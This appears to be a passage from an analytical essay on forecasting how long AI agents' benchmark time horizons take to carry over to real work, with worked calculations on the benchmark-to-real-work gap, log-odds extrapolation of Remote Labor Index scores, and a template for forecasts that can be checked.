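A forecaster can also skip the list of gaps and treat them as one delay. Let G be the time horizon on benchmarks divided by the time horizon on real work. If both double every d months, real work reaches today's benchmark horizon after

d × log₂ G months.

For example, if G is 16, the delay is four doublings, or 14.4 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week in September 2026, so AI systems would reach that horizon on real tasks in late November 2027.

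Estimates of G vary widely. Naam gets 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, and says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the factor at only 2 or 3 for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. In 2025, Lifland used a factor of 20. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, which he took to correspond to ten years on METR's tasks.

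| G | Source | Delay if both horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Redwood Research | 4–6 months |
| 16 | illustration | 14 months |
| 20 | Lifland's 2025 requirement | 16 months |
| 33 | Naam, OpenAI | 18 months |
| 41 | Naam, Google | 19 months |
| 100 | Naam, *AI 2027* scenario | 24 months |

Even a large error in G changes the delay only moderately, because each doubling of G adds 3.6 months. The assumption that both horizons grow at the same rate matters far more. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the horizon on real work doubles only every six months. Over a year, that horizon quadruples, but G still grows from 16 to about 40 and the delay rises from 24 months to 32.

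In OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, the forecast depends heavily on the success rate the forecaster requires. At 50% success, the horizon fitted to the October figures was 2 hours 13 minutes, about an eighteenth of a working week, and it had been doubling every five months. At that rate it would reach a week in about 21 months. At 80% success, the horizon grew only 1.3-fold in seven months, or about one doubling every year and a half. Closing Naam's 33-fold gap at that rate would take nearly eight years. Neither calculation is a good forecast, because both use data from two months and a changing mix of tasks.

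### Drawing a line through two scores

A time horizon can keep doubling, but a success rate can't pass 100%. Forecasters often deal with this by converting a rate p to log-odds,

ln(p / (1−p)),

which has no upper limit. In log-odds, going from 50% to 73% is as large a step as going from 73% to 88%. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages.

The highest automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to a reported 41.3% in November. In log-odds, it rose by 1.32 in about four months, from −1.67 to −0.35. Reaching 90%, which is 2.20 in log-odds, would require a further rise of 2.55. At the same speed, agents would reach 90% about eight months later, in July 2027.

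A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so these two can't show whether the line is right. They also come from different models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Without Fable 5.2, the highest score in November would have been Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3%, and the same calculation would put a score of 90% more than three years away. The 41.3% is based on only 240 projects, and the resulting uncertainty is enough to move the date by about two months either way.

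The test conditions may also have differed. If the November test had a larger budget than July's or used a better AI critic, part of the rise came from a change that won't repeat every four months. Measuring the trend fairly would require testing several models under the same conditions, ideally with the older models run again.

Using the line also means assuming that an agent can score 100%, but reviewers would probably judge an equally skilled second professional's work worse than the first's on some projects. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches they reviewed again. If reviewers would pass a skilled freelancer on 80% of projects, an agent as good as that freelancer would also score 80%, and the line would forecast a score that has little to do with ability.

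Forecasters have made this kind of mistake before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast was that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 88%. It rose to 81%. Some forecasters had argued that scores usually rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. The forecast was off by seven points, and in log-odds the models made only about half the expected progress. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecasters expected too little progress.

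### A short delay, a widening gap or outside limits

Redwood Research estimates the gap at a factor of 2 or 3 and says it is not growing rapidly, which supports the view that real work lags benchmarks by a few months. This estimate can be partly reconciled with OpenAI's data, because adjusting for specialists' speed by the full factor of 10 would shrink the 18-fold gap at 50% success to about twofold.

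Others expect the gap to widen. Naam cites the slow growth of the 80% horizon for OpenAI's models. A Redwood Research author disagrees with him about AI companies' internal tasks but offers some evidence for a widening gap. The author had expected the 50% horizon to be about 4 times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. Agents may therefore be improving fastest on work that a program can check, which is also the easiest work for benchmarks to measure.

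A gap can also appear to widen because agents succeed. Suppose agents take over 60 of a firm's 100 regular jobs, and the firm stops counting those as projects. If the agents then complete 10 of the remaining 40, their recorded success rate is 25%, although they do 70 of the original 100 jobs. Dropping the easier chart task lowered Epoch's scores in the same way. A forecaster has to keep the old jobs in the count to distinguish this effect from a real slowdown.

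Narayanan and Kapoor expect most fields to take decades to change, and they give more weight to safety requirements and the slow spread of technology than to either horizon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reads METR's report as showing no clear bottleneck to faster AI research, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if he is right, the finding applies to a company that can approve its own experiments, which a hospital or a drug company cannot do.

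The length of the delay therefore depends on the project. A delay of a few months is plausible for software that has good tests and that a company can adopt at its own risk. OpenAI's and Redwood Research's figures don't show whether the gap is stable or growing for work with vague instructions and no tests. If a project needs a trial or permit that takes years, the forecaster should estimate that wait first, because better agents may hardly change the completion date.

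### What a forecast has to specify

"Agents will be able to open online shops by the end of 2027" is hard to score because "able to" is ambiguous. It might cover a single shop that an engineer had to rescue several times, or it might require dependable service. The table turns the potter's project into a forecast that someone could check.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Project | Open an online shop for a maker with about forty products, including payment, delivery charges and a returns policy |
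| Standard | The shop takes a real payment, and the owner accepts it after a week of use |
| Budget | €500, including the agent's running costs and failed attempts |
| Permitted help | The owner may prove her identity, supply photographs and approve policies, but not repair the agent's work |
| Deadline | Each shop opens within 30 days, and the last opens by 1 November 2027 |
| Successes required | 18 of 20 shops, counting abandoned ones as failures |

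The number of successes a forecast requires can matter more than its date. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of opening each shop under these rules, independently of the others. It is almost certain to open at least one of the 20, but it has only about a 21% chance of opening at least 18 and about a 1% chance of opening all 20.
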